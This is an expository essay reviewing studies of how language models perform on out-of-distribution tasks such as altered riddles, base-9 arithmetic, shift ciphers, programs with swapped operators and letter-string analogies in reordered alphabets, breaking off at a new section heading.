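# Can prompted language models handle situations unlike their training data?

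## What it means for a task to be unlike the training data

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. People give it a prompt, which may contain a question, an instruction or a few worked examples, and the model writes a continuation. Answering does not change the model, so it has to process the prompt using what it learned in training. Researchers disagree about what happens when the prompt contains a task that was not in the training text. The model might work out the task, or it might give the stored answer to a different task that looks similar.

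In an old riddle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds him and one of the three. He can't leave the wolf alone with the goat, or the goat alone with the cabbage, because the first would eat the second. The well-known solution takes seven crossings, and the goat is on board for three of them. If the boat can hold the farmer and two of the three, he needs only three crossings. He takes the wolf and the cabbage over first, then returns for the goat. Someone who recites the old solution still gets everything across, but makes four unnecessary crossings because they have answered the original riddle instead of the changed one.

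Researchers have tried versions of this on models. In one from *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (2024), the boat has three separate compartments, so a single crossing is enough. The prompt took the model through a long list of checks, including one for ethics and one for Bayesian updates, and the model gave the single crossing. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) made the riddle harder instead in *GIM*, a set of test problems from Meta. Their raft carries 70 kg, the passenger weighs 60 kg, and holding a dove takes 5 kg off the load. The textbook solution fails, and a solver has to satisfy five interacting constraints at once.

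*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took thirty riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed to explain it. Nine models answered each item ten times and got 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered versions right. A hundred adults got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions right. The human figures exclude answers from people who already knew the riddle, but the same exclusion was not possible for the models. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models supplied a trick where none was needed.

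Individual models varied widely around the averages. By the study's regression estimates, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 98.8% to 30.1%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%. All nine models answered with extended reasoning off, under a prompt that asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, so the scores reflect quick replies. A question in riddle form that ends "How is this possible?" also hints at a trick. Fascendini and colleagues grant that following the hint may be statistically rational, but argue that the models still failed to check whether the content justified doing so. That seems right for the low scorers, but Gemini 3.1 Pro got the same hint and mostly did check.

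### From text prediction to reasoning models

Developers first split the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. This lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, report that Google's PaLM has 540 billion weights and was trained on an estimated 780 billion tokens of text, 5% of it program code.

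A model at this stage is called a base model. Its training distribution is the range of texts and tasks it has trained on and how often each occurs. Developers usually then train the model on instructions paired with good answers, or with rewards that reflect human ratings.

A prompted model receives its task as input text, with no change to its weights. Researchers use the term "in-context learning" for performing a task from instructions or examples in the prompt alone. The name is a little misleading, since the model retains nothing once the prompt is gone.

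A model may also write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. A base model will often do this if the prompt shows it how. A reasoning model is trained further, usually by reinforcement learning (attempts that end well earn a reward), to write a long chain of thought before answering. The effect of reasoning is easiest to see when the weights stay the same. Patel and colleagues ran Google's Gemma 4 31B with its reasoning off and on. With reasoning on, its ability score rose from −0.85 to +0.17, on a leaderboard whose scores span about three units.

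The evidence from altered puzzles points the same way but is harder to interpret. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles for *PHANTOM RECALL*. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% of them, and its non-reasoning model GPT-4o solved 29.5%. These are different models, so differences other than chain of thought may account for part of the gap. Some of the altered puzzles are also flawed. In one, three ants on a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the intended chance of a collision is zero. The models treated "clockwise" as a mistake, assumed that each ant picks a direction at random and answered three quarters, as many careful readers would have.

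The harness, the software around the model that every test runs through, can also change a score even when the model stays the same. It controls what the model sees, remembers and can use. A harness that cuts off long answers will make a reasoning model look worse than it is.

### Ways of being new

A task or input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it appears rarely or never in the training distribution. The term means little unless we specify in what respect the task or input is rare. For example, most long sentences are new as exact strings of words, but people wouldn't call reading them a novel task.

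New wording is the shallowest way a task can differ from the training data, and it is useful for testing models. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made 97 famous puzzles trivial with small edits. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both take on the third colour. The task is to decide whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They can't. Each meeting changes the difference between any two colour counts by 0 or 3. For one colour to remain, the other two counts must both reach zero, so their difference must start as a multiple of 3. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4. If the 13 is changed to 15, each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, which turns them all maroon.

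On the trivial versions, o3 dropped from 87.6% to 74.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%, and GPT-4o from 75.3% to 19.6%. The researchers then retold 64 of the trivial puzzles in a new setting, for example with football fans in place of chameleons. Every model did better on the retold puzzles than on the more familiar versions. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52% and o3 from 75% to 80%. So the models could often handle the logic, but the resemblance to a famous puzzle got in the way.

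A task can also be longer than usual even though each step is easy. Malek and colleagues asked models which of four assignments of truth values makes a logical formula true. OpenAI's o1 was always right on formulas four levels deep, but on formulas twelve levels deep it was right 35% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A model could have the right method and still fail on long tasks because it sometimes makes mistakes in carrying it out. A solver that gets every step right with probability 0.99 finishes a hundred steps without an error only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

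A task can also require a solver to combine steps it knows individually but has never had to put together. A counterfactual task changes one rule of a familiar task so that the usual answer is wrong. In base 9, for example, 5 + 4 is written 10. The altered riddles are similar, but they change a condition of the story rather than a rule of the world. Tasks in which the solver must discover an unstated rule from examples are harder still, at least in principle. The ARC-AGI puzzles are of this kind, and François Chollet based them on a distinction between skill at a task and intelligence, by which he means efficiency at acquiring new skills.

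A model can be good at one of these and bad at another. "It fails out of distribution" is therefore half a sentence.

### Unlike the prompt, or unlike the training data

A test item may also differ from the examples in the prompt, which is separate from whether it differs from the training data. Much of the work from 2023 was about differences from the prompt examples.

That year, in *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models*, Saparov, Pang and colleagues gave four models eight worked proofs each and then asked for a proof of a different shape. The new proof could require a rule missing from the examples, more steps, more premises per step, or several rules at once. The proofs were about "wumpuses" and other invented creatures, so knowledge of real animals didn't help. A program translated each sentence of the model's proof into logic and checked whether it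 followed.

The models could combine rules that the examples had shown only one at a time. In some cases they did this better than after examples that already contained combinations, the opposite of what one would expect from ordinary training on the same examples. They had trouble with longer proofs, and they needed to see an example before they could use proof by cases or proof by contradiction. In one failure, the premises established that Max was a tumpus, a rompus or a lempus, and GPT-3.5 stated that he was a tumpus and continued the proof from there. Both techniques are in any logic textbook, so although they were missing from the prompt, they were hardly unlike the training data.

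Mueller and colleagues used ambiguous prompts. The examples turned statements into questions, and all of them fit either of two rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. Both rules give the same question for "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn", but for "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", only moving the main auxiliary ("haven't") gives a grammatical question. A model that used word order alone would score 100% on sentences like the examples and 0% on sentences where the rules give different questions.

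The results varied widely between models, and size did not explain the differences. Models trained on more program code generally did better. CodeLlama, for example, beat Llama 2 at forming questions despite having half as many weights. On this task, chains of thought tended to raise scores on sentences like the examples but did little for other sentences. All these models are now years out of date, so their scores are not evidence about current ones. But the experiment's design shows the difference between a task that is unlike the prompt and one that is unlike the training data. English questions are common throughout the training data, and the test sentences were new only relative to the eight examples in the prompt. Conversely, if a prompt teaches an invented code with eight examples and then asks for a ninth, the test item is just like the prompt but unlike anything in training.

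### Degrees of memorisation

Memorisation means succeeding by recalling an answer, a template or a narrow procedure from training, while generalisation means succeeding on cases the model could not solve by recalling those it has seen. The difference is one of degree, because what a model retains can range from a string of words to a rule that covers every case.

A task is most like the training data when its exact text appears there. Fascendini and colleagues tested for this by giving each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asking for the rest word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the riddles almost verbatim.

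A template is looser. An example is assuming that a question that looks like a riddle must have a pun or a horse with an odd name as its answer. A procedure that works for one family of problems is looser still. When o1 got the trivial chameleon puzzle from Malek and colleagues, it went through a remainder argument like the one for the original, found no contradiction and concluded that all the chameleons can turn maroon. The conclusion is true, but the lack of a contradiction doesn't prove it, and o1 never mentioned that purple and yellow pair off. It applied the procedure one step past where it works. A general rule is at the far end of this range and would settle the question for any starting numbers.

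*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) describes a way to probe the lower part of this range. It uses knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which. A program changes one person's statement, or part of it, so that the puzzle has a different unique solution but nearly the same text, and the same principle still solves it at about the same difficulty. A model that has only stored the original answer will get the new puzzle wrong, but the test doesn't distinguish a narrow procedure from a general rule, because a model with either will still get it right.

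This is why "memorised or reasoned?" has no yes-or-no answer. Across the nine models in the riddle study, recalling a riddle's text more closely by one standard deviation was associated with 43% higher odds of solving the original and 24% lower odds of solving its altered version. But Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recited the same share of riddles, and one solved about 30% of the altered versions while the other solved about 91%. Memorising the original therefore did not determine whether a model would check it against the new text. Models also learn general rules in training, and applying one is more than recall, as when a pupil uses the long division she learned at school. A claim that models only retrieve needs to specify whether they retrieve sentences or methods, because the two predict different results.

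### Why this is hard to test

The obvious way to check whether a task is unlike the training data is to search the data for it. For leading models, only the developer can do this, because the data are secret. The data are also huge, and even Llama 2, a mid-sized model by today's standards, was trained on two trillion tokens. A search can find exact copies in that much text, but it easily misses paraphrases and translations. Test items and close copies of them get into the training data because developers collect text from websites that host the tests, and from blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the answers. Researchers call this contamination.

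Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried to measure how similar test questions are to the training data without access to that data. They took 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, with nine from each of its 57 subjects. They then examined six models from 2024 and 2025 in three ways.

- They searched the web for each question. A question counted as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences turned up in the top results along with the correct answer. This flagged 13.8%.
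- They had GPT-4o reword 100 other questions so that key people and things appeared only indirectly. Average accuracy fell by 7.0 points, from 61.5% to 54.5%. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B lost 14.6 points each, while GPT-4o lost nothing.
- They hid a wrong answer option, or one long word of the question, and asked the models to restore it. This flagged 72.5% on average.

The audit's contamination estimates range from 13.8% to 72.5%, which reflects how poor its tests are. Finding a question through web search doesn't show that it was in the training data. With nine questions per subject, the 66.7% figure for philosophy represents only six questions. The audit's "estimated performance gain" from contamination (4 points overall) is accuracy multiplied by the contamination rate and a constant of 0.4, so it adds no new evidence. The 72.5% figure is the least reliable, because a model that knows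 the subject can often guess a missing word from the sentence around it, but the audit compares its results with blind guessing from the whole vocabulary. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the original questions, barely above chance if each has four options, and never restored a hidden word, which looks like a fault in the test rather than a fact about the model. The rewording result is more reliable, though indirect questions may simply be harder to understand.

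Since nobody can rule out contamination after the fact, the better studies account for it in their design. Patel and colleagues had experts write 820 new problems, spending about eleven working hours on each, and kept them all private until they had tested the models. They have now published 615 and held back 205. If later models do much better on the published problems than on the hidden ones, leakage is the likely reason. Other researchers use programs to generate new problems. Altered riddles are a third option and take little work, because the original can appear in the training data any number of times. The original answer is wrong for the altered riddle, so a model that gives it has recalled it from training.

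## Familiar tasks under changed rules

To add 27 and 62, most people add the units, carry a 1 if the result needs a second digit, and then add the tens. In base 10 this gives 89. The same method works in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and "10" stands for nine. 7 + 2 is nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. 2 + 6 + 1 is also nine, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. The answer is 100, but someone who had only memorised base-10 sums would say 89. We can check the answer by converting to base 10, where the two numbers are 25 and 56 and their sum is 81, which is 9 × 9, or 100 in base 9.

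*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to eleven pairs of tasks. The default version of each task follows the rule that most text assumes, and the counterfactual version changes that rule but needs the same general method. If the two versions are equally hard, a model with a general method should do about equally well on both, while a model whose procedure fits only the default should do worse on the counterfactual. The counterfactual tasks are out-of-distribution only in the sense that their rules are much rarer than the usual ones, since textbooks do cover base 9 and guitarists do retune their strings.

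The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM 2, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The table shows GPT-4's percentage accuracy with that instruction, except for writing programs, which the team tested only without it. A range covers several versions of the changed rule.

| Task | Default rule | Changed rule | Default | Changed |
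|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 |
| Predict a program's output | Python, which counts positions from 0 | Counting from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Write a program | Python, as above | Counting from 1 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Find a sentence's main subject and verb | English word order | Five other orders | 76.0 | 66.0–70.0 |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises that fit common sense | Premises that violate it | 98.8 | 82.7 |
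| Locate objects in a room | Usual directions | Swapped, rotated or shuffled directions | 98.0 | 9.0–71.0 |
| Draw an object with code | Upright | Upside down or rotated | 86.0 | 47.0–52.0 |
| Finger guitar chords | Standard tuning | Five other tunings | 42.5 | 10.0–25.8 |
| Name a given note of a famous tune | C major | Other keys | 64.3 | 44.9 |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Usual starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 |
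| Complete a set in the card game SET | Usual rule | New rule for one attribute | 100.0 | 61.0 |

These scores come from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and don't describe what models can do now. The design is still relevant, as are the questions about how to interpret a drop in scores when the rules change.

### Had the models understood the new rule?

A model might fail in base 9 because it ignored the words "base 9" and added as usual. Wu and colleagues therefore gave each model an easier task under the same instructions. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next (in base 9, 30 follows 28). For programs, they asked simple questions such as which character is at position 4 of "qrstu", which is "u" if counting starts at 0 and "t" if it starts at 1. GPT-4 got 90% of the base-9 checks and 90.9% of the programming checks right, so missed instructions can't explain most of its errors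 on the main tasks.

It is less clear that the weaker models understood the rule. Half of the base-9 checks asked for the number after one ending in 8. The other half used numbers ending in 0, where the next number looks the same in any base, so a model that ignored the base would score 50%. Claude 1.3 scored 47.5% and PaLM 2 scored 53.5%. Both then got less than 3% of the base-9 sums right, but they seem never to have understood the rule. If so, we can learn little from their scores about how general their method of adding was.

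The card game SET gives a different reason for caution, because GPT-4's perfect score under the usual rule overstated how well it could play even the ordinary game. Each card shows one, two or three copies of a figure with some colour, shape and shading. Three cards form a set if each attribute, including number, is the same on all three or different on all three. Two open green ovals and one solid green diamond therefore need three striped green squiggles. Under the changed rule, exactly two of the cards must agree in number, so the third card must show one or two squiggles instead. When GPT-4 was shown two cards of a set, it always found the missing card under the usual rule and found it 61% of the time under the changed one. When it was shown only one card, its score under the usual rule fell to 24%, and with no cards it fell to 15%.

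Some changes were also easy to undo. When the researchers made premises absurd by replacing "dogs" with "headphones", a model could treat "headphones" as a label for dogs and solve the original problem. Wu and colleagues suspect this is why scores on the logic task held up so well. A model has no such shortcut when Python counts from 1, because subtracting 1 from every index gives wrong results for dictionaries, which look things up by key.

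In the theory of causation, "counterfactual" often refers to what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. Working that out can be more demanding than applying a changed rule, because it can require inferring a hidden fact from what did happen. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that base-9 addition involves no hidden fact, since the prompt gives the base. GPT-4o solved 93.1% of school-level word problems when it only had to apply a change and 68.6% when it also had to infer a hidden fact.

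### What carried over

GPT-4 scored a poor 38.6% on addition in base 9, but a model that recited base-10 answers would have scored zero, because Wu and colleagues kept only sums whose answers differ between the two bases. Something GPT-4 had learned about addition therefore carried over to a base it had rarely seen.

Wu and colleagues also found that default and changed-rule scores tended to rise and fall together. Longer sums were harder in every base. Notes later in a tune, more missing cards in SET and unusual chords tended to lower both scores, and models that did better on the default task usually did better on the changed one. Wu and colleagues take this as further evidence that some of the reasoning transfers, and they conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. The correlation is weaker evidence than the scores themselves, because a model that used a separate procedure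 for each version of a task could still do worse on longer problems in both. There were exceptions. On the room task, GPT-4 had the best default score and the largest drop, while PaLM 2 did better with north and south swapped (95%) than with the usual directions (84%). Plotting software may explain PaLM 2's result, because some of it measures height upwards and some downwards, so both conventions are common in code.

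When the numbers being added grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 74.0% to 9.1% in base 16. Wu and colleagues take the slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memorisation. GPT-4 can't have memorised the sums themselves, though, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, far too many for most of them to appear in the training text with their answers. More plausibly, it had a fairly reliable procedure for addition that worked mainly in base 10.

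Putting worked sums in the prompt before the question closed most of the gap between base 10 and the other bases. GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% with no examples to 67.0% with two, 85.8% with eight and 88.4% with sixteen, compared with 99.9% in base 10 with sixteen. In base 8, a single example raised accuracy from 60.2% to 97.3%. In base 11, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 25.7% with one example, then rose to 86.9% with more. Wu and colleagues guess that the letters used as extra digits confused the model.

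The researchers rightly stress that the gap never closed and that the gains were levelling off. An error rate of 11.6% against 0.1% is a large difference in practical use. But sixteen examples can't contain the answers to a thousand new sums, so GPT-4 either already had a method that would work in base 9 and failed to use it without help, or pieced one together from the examples. Either explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model only looks up answers.

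### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

A model can also do worse when the task stays the same and only the answer becomes less likely as a piece of text. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) predicted this from the way models learn. Autoregression is the text prediction that models are trained on, and the "embers" are its traces in tasks unrelated to guessing the next word.

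"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". To decode any message, we move each letter back 13 places. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. Some of the improbable sentences were scrambled, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

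To see why probability shouldn't matter, let c be the coded text and s a candidate for the original sentence. The decoder should pick the s with the highest P(s | c), and Bayes' rule gives

P(s | c) ∝ P(c | s) × P(s).

P(s) is the general probability of the sentence s, and P(c | s) is the probability that encoding s produces the ciphertext c. A cipher is deterministic, so P(c | s) is 1 for the right sentence and 0 for every other. The product of the two probabilities is therefore zero for every wrong sentence, however common, and highest for the right one, even if nobody has written it before.

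A trained model's estimates are only approximate, so it gives some wrong sentences a little probability. In one test the right answer was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". In rot-13 these words differ by one letter ("chanted" is "punagrq" and "changed" is "punatrq"). If a model puts P(c | s) at 0.9 for the right sentence and 0.05 for the wrong one, but the wrong one is a hundred times as common in text, the products are in the ratio 0.9 to 5, and the model prefers the wrong sentence with a probability of about 85%. These numbers are illustrative, and the model need not perform this multiplication internally for the argument to hold. The argument fits the results of McCoy and colleagues. When they changed one word of an ordinary sentence to make it odd, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the ordinary sentence more often than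 the right one.

The probability of the output also affected accuracy on tasks other than ciphers. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it wasn't. When the task was to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, the scores were 83% and 2%. The probability of the input mattered much less on most tasks. The clear exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, where a model can't work out the answer, so it has to come from the training data.

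Like Wu and colleagues, McCoy and colleagues varied the rule, trying all 25 possible shifts. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in a large collection of web text, and under 3% with every other shift. Rot-13 has an advantage because moving 13 places forwards or backwards gives the same result, so a solver who mixes up the direction still gets it right. Shifts of 1 and 3 have no such advantage, so familiarity remains the best explanation. The scores come from prompts that asked directly for an answer. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them.

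In a short follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran some of the same tasks on the September 2024 preview of OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. Rare versions of common tasks were largely no longer a problem. o1 scored 99.9% when asked to form acronyms from the second letter of each word, compared with 100% when asked to use the first letter.

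o1 still did worse when the correct answer was improbable. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It also wrote longer chains of thought for improbable answers on all four tasks that the team used to test this. When the researchers made the tasks harder, o1 again did better on common tasks than on unusual ones. With lists of words that all began with "i", it was clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. Near-perfect scores on the easy lists had hidden this difference. Reasoning therefore made o1 much better at unusual tasks, but how unusual a task was still affected its performance.

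### Programs in which plus means minus

Computer programs allow a stricter version of the experiment because a researcher can write down every rule the model needs. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a small language resembling C. Its test, PLSemanticsBench (published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026), prompts the model with a program and the formal rules for running it, written in one of two notations.

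In one version, the researchers swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that + subtracts, − adds and < means "greater than". In the other, they replaced operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian-Albanian script, which appears in hardly any text. Other researchers have similarly renamed the actions in planning puzzles. Programmers also redefine operators in real code. Python, for example, lets them make + subtract for their own data types.

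One example program sets x to 9 + 4, then sets y to 1 if x < 3 and to 2 otherwise. Under the swapped rules, + means "minus" and < means "greater than", so x is 5, the condition holds, and y is 1. A model that applies the new meaning of + but the old meaning of < also gets 5 for x, but it then sets y to 2, and that error can make later steps wrong too.

The researchers set three tasks:

- predict the values of all variables when the program ends;
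- list the rules that apply, in order, for short runs in which the variables don't change until the last step;
- write out the whole run, with every rule and every intermediate state.

They tested eleven models. Four were ordinary models (Llama 3.3 70B, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o-mini), and seven were reasoning models (QwQ 32B, three models from DeepSeek's R1 family, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). They first checked whether the models could match formal rules to plain-English descriptions, and most did so almost perfectly, including for the swapped rules.

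The first task used programs of about 19 lines adapted from coding exercises, and most models did very badly when operators swapped meanings. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 78% with the ordinary meanings to 2% with the swapped ones. It scored 38% with the rare letters, so familiar symbols with new meanings lowered its score more than unfamiliar symbols did. The chain of thought had raised its ordinary score from 26% to 78% but didn't help with the swapped operators, presumably because the model wrote out the steps using the old meanings.

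Reasoning models varied widely. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen fell from 95% to 3% in the second notation. QwQ scored 71% on swapped operators in one notation and 7% in the other, though both describe the same language. GPT-5-mini scored 79% in both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and 98%, within three points of its scores with ordinary operators. It was also the most consistent model at picking the rules, scoring 90% to 99% across all versions.

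CosmicAI's *Exploring the question “Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning…”*, a summary from a research institute that helped fund the work, describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only model that did reliably well on all three tasks. That description is generous for the third task, where Gemini wrote out complete runs correctly only 25% to 35% of the time, although changing the rules didn't lower that figure. Seven of the eleven models never got a run right. Gemini could be following the rules quite well and still score this low, because one mistake anywhere in a run counts as failure. A typical run has 20 steps, and a model that got each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would complete 36% of runs correctly.

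Longer programs were much harder. On translated competition programs of about 106 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro still found the right final values 94% of the time with ordinary operators and 85% to 87% with swapped ones. The third set consisted of randomly generated programs, typically 794 lines long with loops nested six deep. On these, Gemini scored 69% with ordinary operators, 26% or 39% with swapped ones, depending on the notation, and just under 50% with rare letters. GPT-5-mini scored at most 17% with swapped operators.

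The models thus fail on nested code partly because they struggle to run complicated programs under any rules, and partly because the new rules cause additional errors only when the program is complicated. The random programs contain far more code than the competition programs, including branches that never run, and far more dependencies between variables. In their statistical analysis, the researchers also attribute the failure to program size and the flow of data. The length of the run is not the main reason, since the random programs typically take 190 steps to finish and the competition programs take 180.

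Models split each rare letter into several tokens, which roughly doubled the length of the longest prompts, so some of that drop may be unrelated to unfamiliar meanings. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) reuses the swapped operators but chooses new symbols that are each a single token. The newest models in PLSemanticsBench date from 2025, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's results are better read as a minimum for what the best models can do now.

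### Are changed rules harder for people too?

Most people would be slower and less accurate in base 9 than in base 10, but we don't conclude from this that they only recite memorized sums. Wu and colleagues accept that their paired tasks may not be equally hard. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than in base 10, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. A musician asked to name the fourth note of a tune in an unusual key may have to recall it in the usual key and then transpose it. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people might do worse when they have little time but would manage if they could think and check their work, though they collected no human data to test this.

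GPT-4 scored higher in base 16 than in base 11 (74.0% against 56.5%), even though base 16 needs six new digits and base 11 only one. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, but familiarity easily does, because programmers use base 16 all the time. Programmers would surely find base 16 easier than base 11 too. Habits can also slow people down. For example, they take longer to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in blue. So doing worse under changed rules, or better under common ones, doesn't set models apart from people.

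A better comparison is with a person who has enough time. With a pencil and an alphabet, a person can decode a nonsense sentence as reliably as a sensible one, only more slowly. The models of 2023 did badly by this standard, since GPT-4 got most base-9 sums wrong even when it wrote out its steps. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on short programs. Lack of time may also have affected the results on Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles, which the models had to answer with extended reasoning off.

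Those riddles don't show whether changed rules are harder for people, because the changes made the riddles easier. Letter-string analogies in a rearranged alphabet come closer to a fair test, since researchers have given them to both people and models. The nested programs are very hard for people even under the usual rules. Hardly any programmer could trace 794 lines of random code by hand without a mistake, so 69% with ordinary operators isn't a bad score for a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a further 30 to 43 points when the operators swapped meanings, which is harder to excuse, although a tired programmer might well lose some accuracy too.

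## Invented alphabets and languages

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees a change to one row of letters and has to make the same change to another. If a b c becomes a b d, then i j k becomes i j l. To make the task unfamiliar, researchers reorder the alphabet. Suppose the new alphabet begins x y l k w, and the solver has to change y l k in the same way that x y l becomes x y k. In this alphabet k comes after l, so the example replaces the last letter with the next one. The letter after k is w, so the answer is y l w. A solver using the ordinary alphabet would interpret the change from l to k as one letter back and answer y l j.

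The prompt contains the whole order that a solver needs, so adults and children can take the same test as models.

### The dispute over letter strings

Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu began the dispute with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2023. They gave people and GPT-3 four kinds of analogy problem, including letter strings in the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on most of them, without any examples to learn from. Webb and his co-authors concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in a model trained only to predict text.

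The letter strings involved six kinds of change. For instance, a string could gain a letter at the end, lose a repeated letter, or go from jumbled to sorted. Some problems also added "generalisations", which are further differences between the example and the question. If a b c becomes a b d, a solver may have to work out that i i j j k k becomes i i j j l l. But puzzles like these had been in print for decades, and the alphabet is one of the most common sequences in text.

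In *Response* (2023), Hodel and West therefore reordered the alphabet and used larger steps, so that x y l in the alphabet above would become x y w. In the sorting and repairing puzzles, the whole row skipped letters, so a c e g counted as correctly ordered. GPT-3's scores fell significantly, while people's stayed high. Hodel and West used the human scores to check that the altered puzzles made sense, not as a target for GPT-3, because a model's failure means little if people can't see the answer either.

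Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then found that GPT-4 also did worse on altered alphabets. Their fuller study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), covers GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Like Wu and colleagues, they checked whether solvers understood the new alphabet. People scored higher on average than each model no matter how many generalisations a problem had, and were substantially ahead on the simplest problems, which had none.

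Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), which appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. They argued that the altered puzzles test counting as well as analogy, because a solver must find a letter in an unfamiliar list and move a set number of places along it. Language models of the time counted badly, so Webb and his colleagues let GPT-4 write and run short programs. GPT-4 then solved the puzzles roughly as well as people did and explained its solutions accurately. It did significantly worse when it couldn't run programs, scoring about as low as its critics had found.

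The reply shows that GPT-4 grasped the relation in most of these puzzles and that its failures came later, in applying it. If GPT-4 had only been recalling old puzzles, a program that counts would not have helped, because the program would have had nothing correct to count. GPT-4 had to recognize that the last letter moves one place along, and then write code that does this for an alphabet it had almost certainly never seen.

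It is still unclear how robust the ability is. Difficulty with counting is a good explanation for the errors when the letters move two places. It is a weaker one when they move one place, because the solver only has to find k in a list on the page and read the next letter. That hardly requires counting, and people do it without a computer. The original claim was also about GPT-3 working from text alone, so GPT-4's success with a program doesn't support it. Hodel and West were right that GPT-3's scores on ordinary strings overstated how far its skill extended, but the reply gives a reason not to attribute the whole drop to poor analogical reasoning.

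### Children, adults and models

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, compared children, adults and language models on simple items such as "a b becomes a c, so j k becomes what?" (The answer is j l.) They also set the same kind of problem in the Greek alphabet (near transfer) and with a list of symbols (far transfer). Children and adults easily carried their skill over to both, but the models did not. If models were weak only at counting, they should have had less trouble with the Greek alphabet, since it is also familiar.

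In a reordered Latin alphabet, the ordinary order can mislead a solver, as it does when someone answers y l j. Habit alone can't explain failures with arbitrary symbols, because they have no ordinary order to compete with the one in the prompt. Rarity is a poor explanation for trouble with Greek, because Greek letters are common in mathematical and scientific text, and a model will have seen them in order far more often than most children have.

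The study isn't fully independent of the earlier dispute, since Mitchell contributed to both. Stevenson and colleagues limit their conclusion to the models they tested, which they say still struggle with robust transfer. A reasoning model could avoid some of the difficulty by numbering the letters in its chain of thought, much as the code does in the reply by Webb and his co-authors. The results for GPT-4 don't show how well that would work.

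### Languages drawn at random

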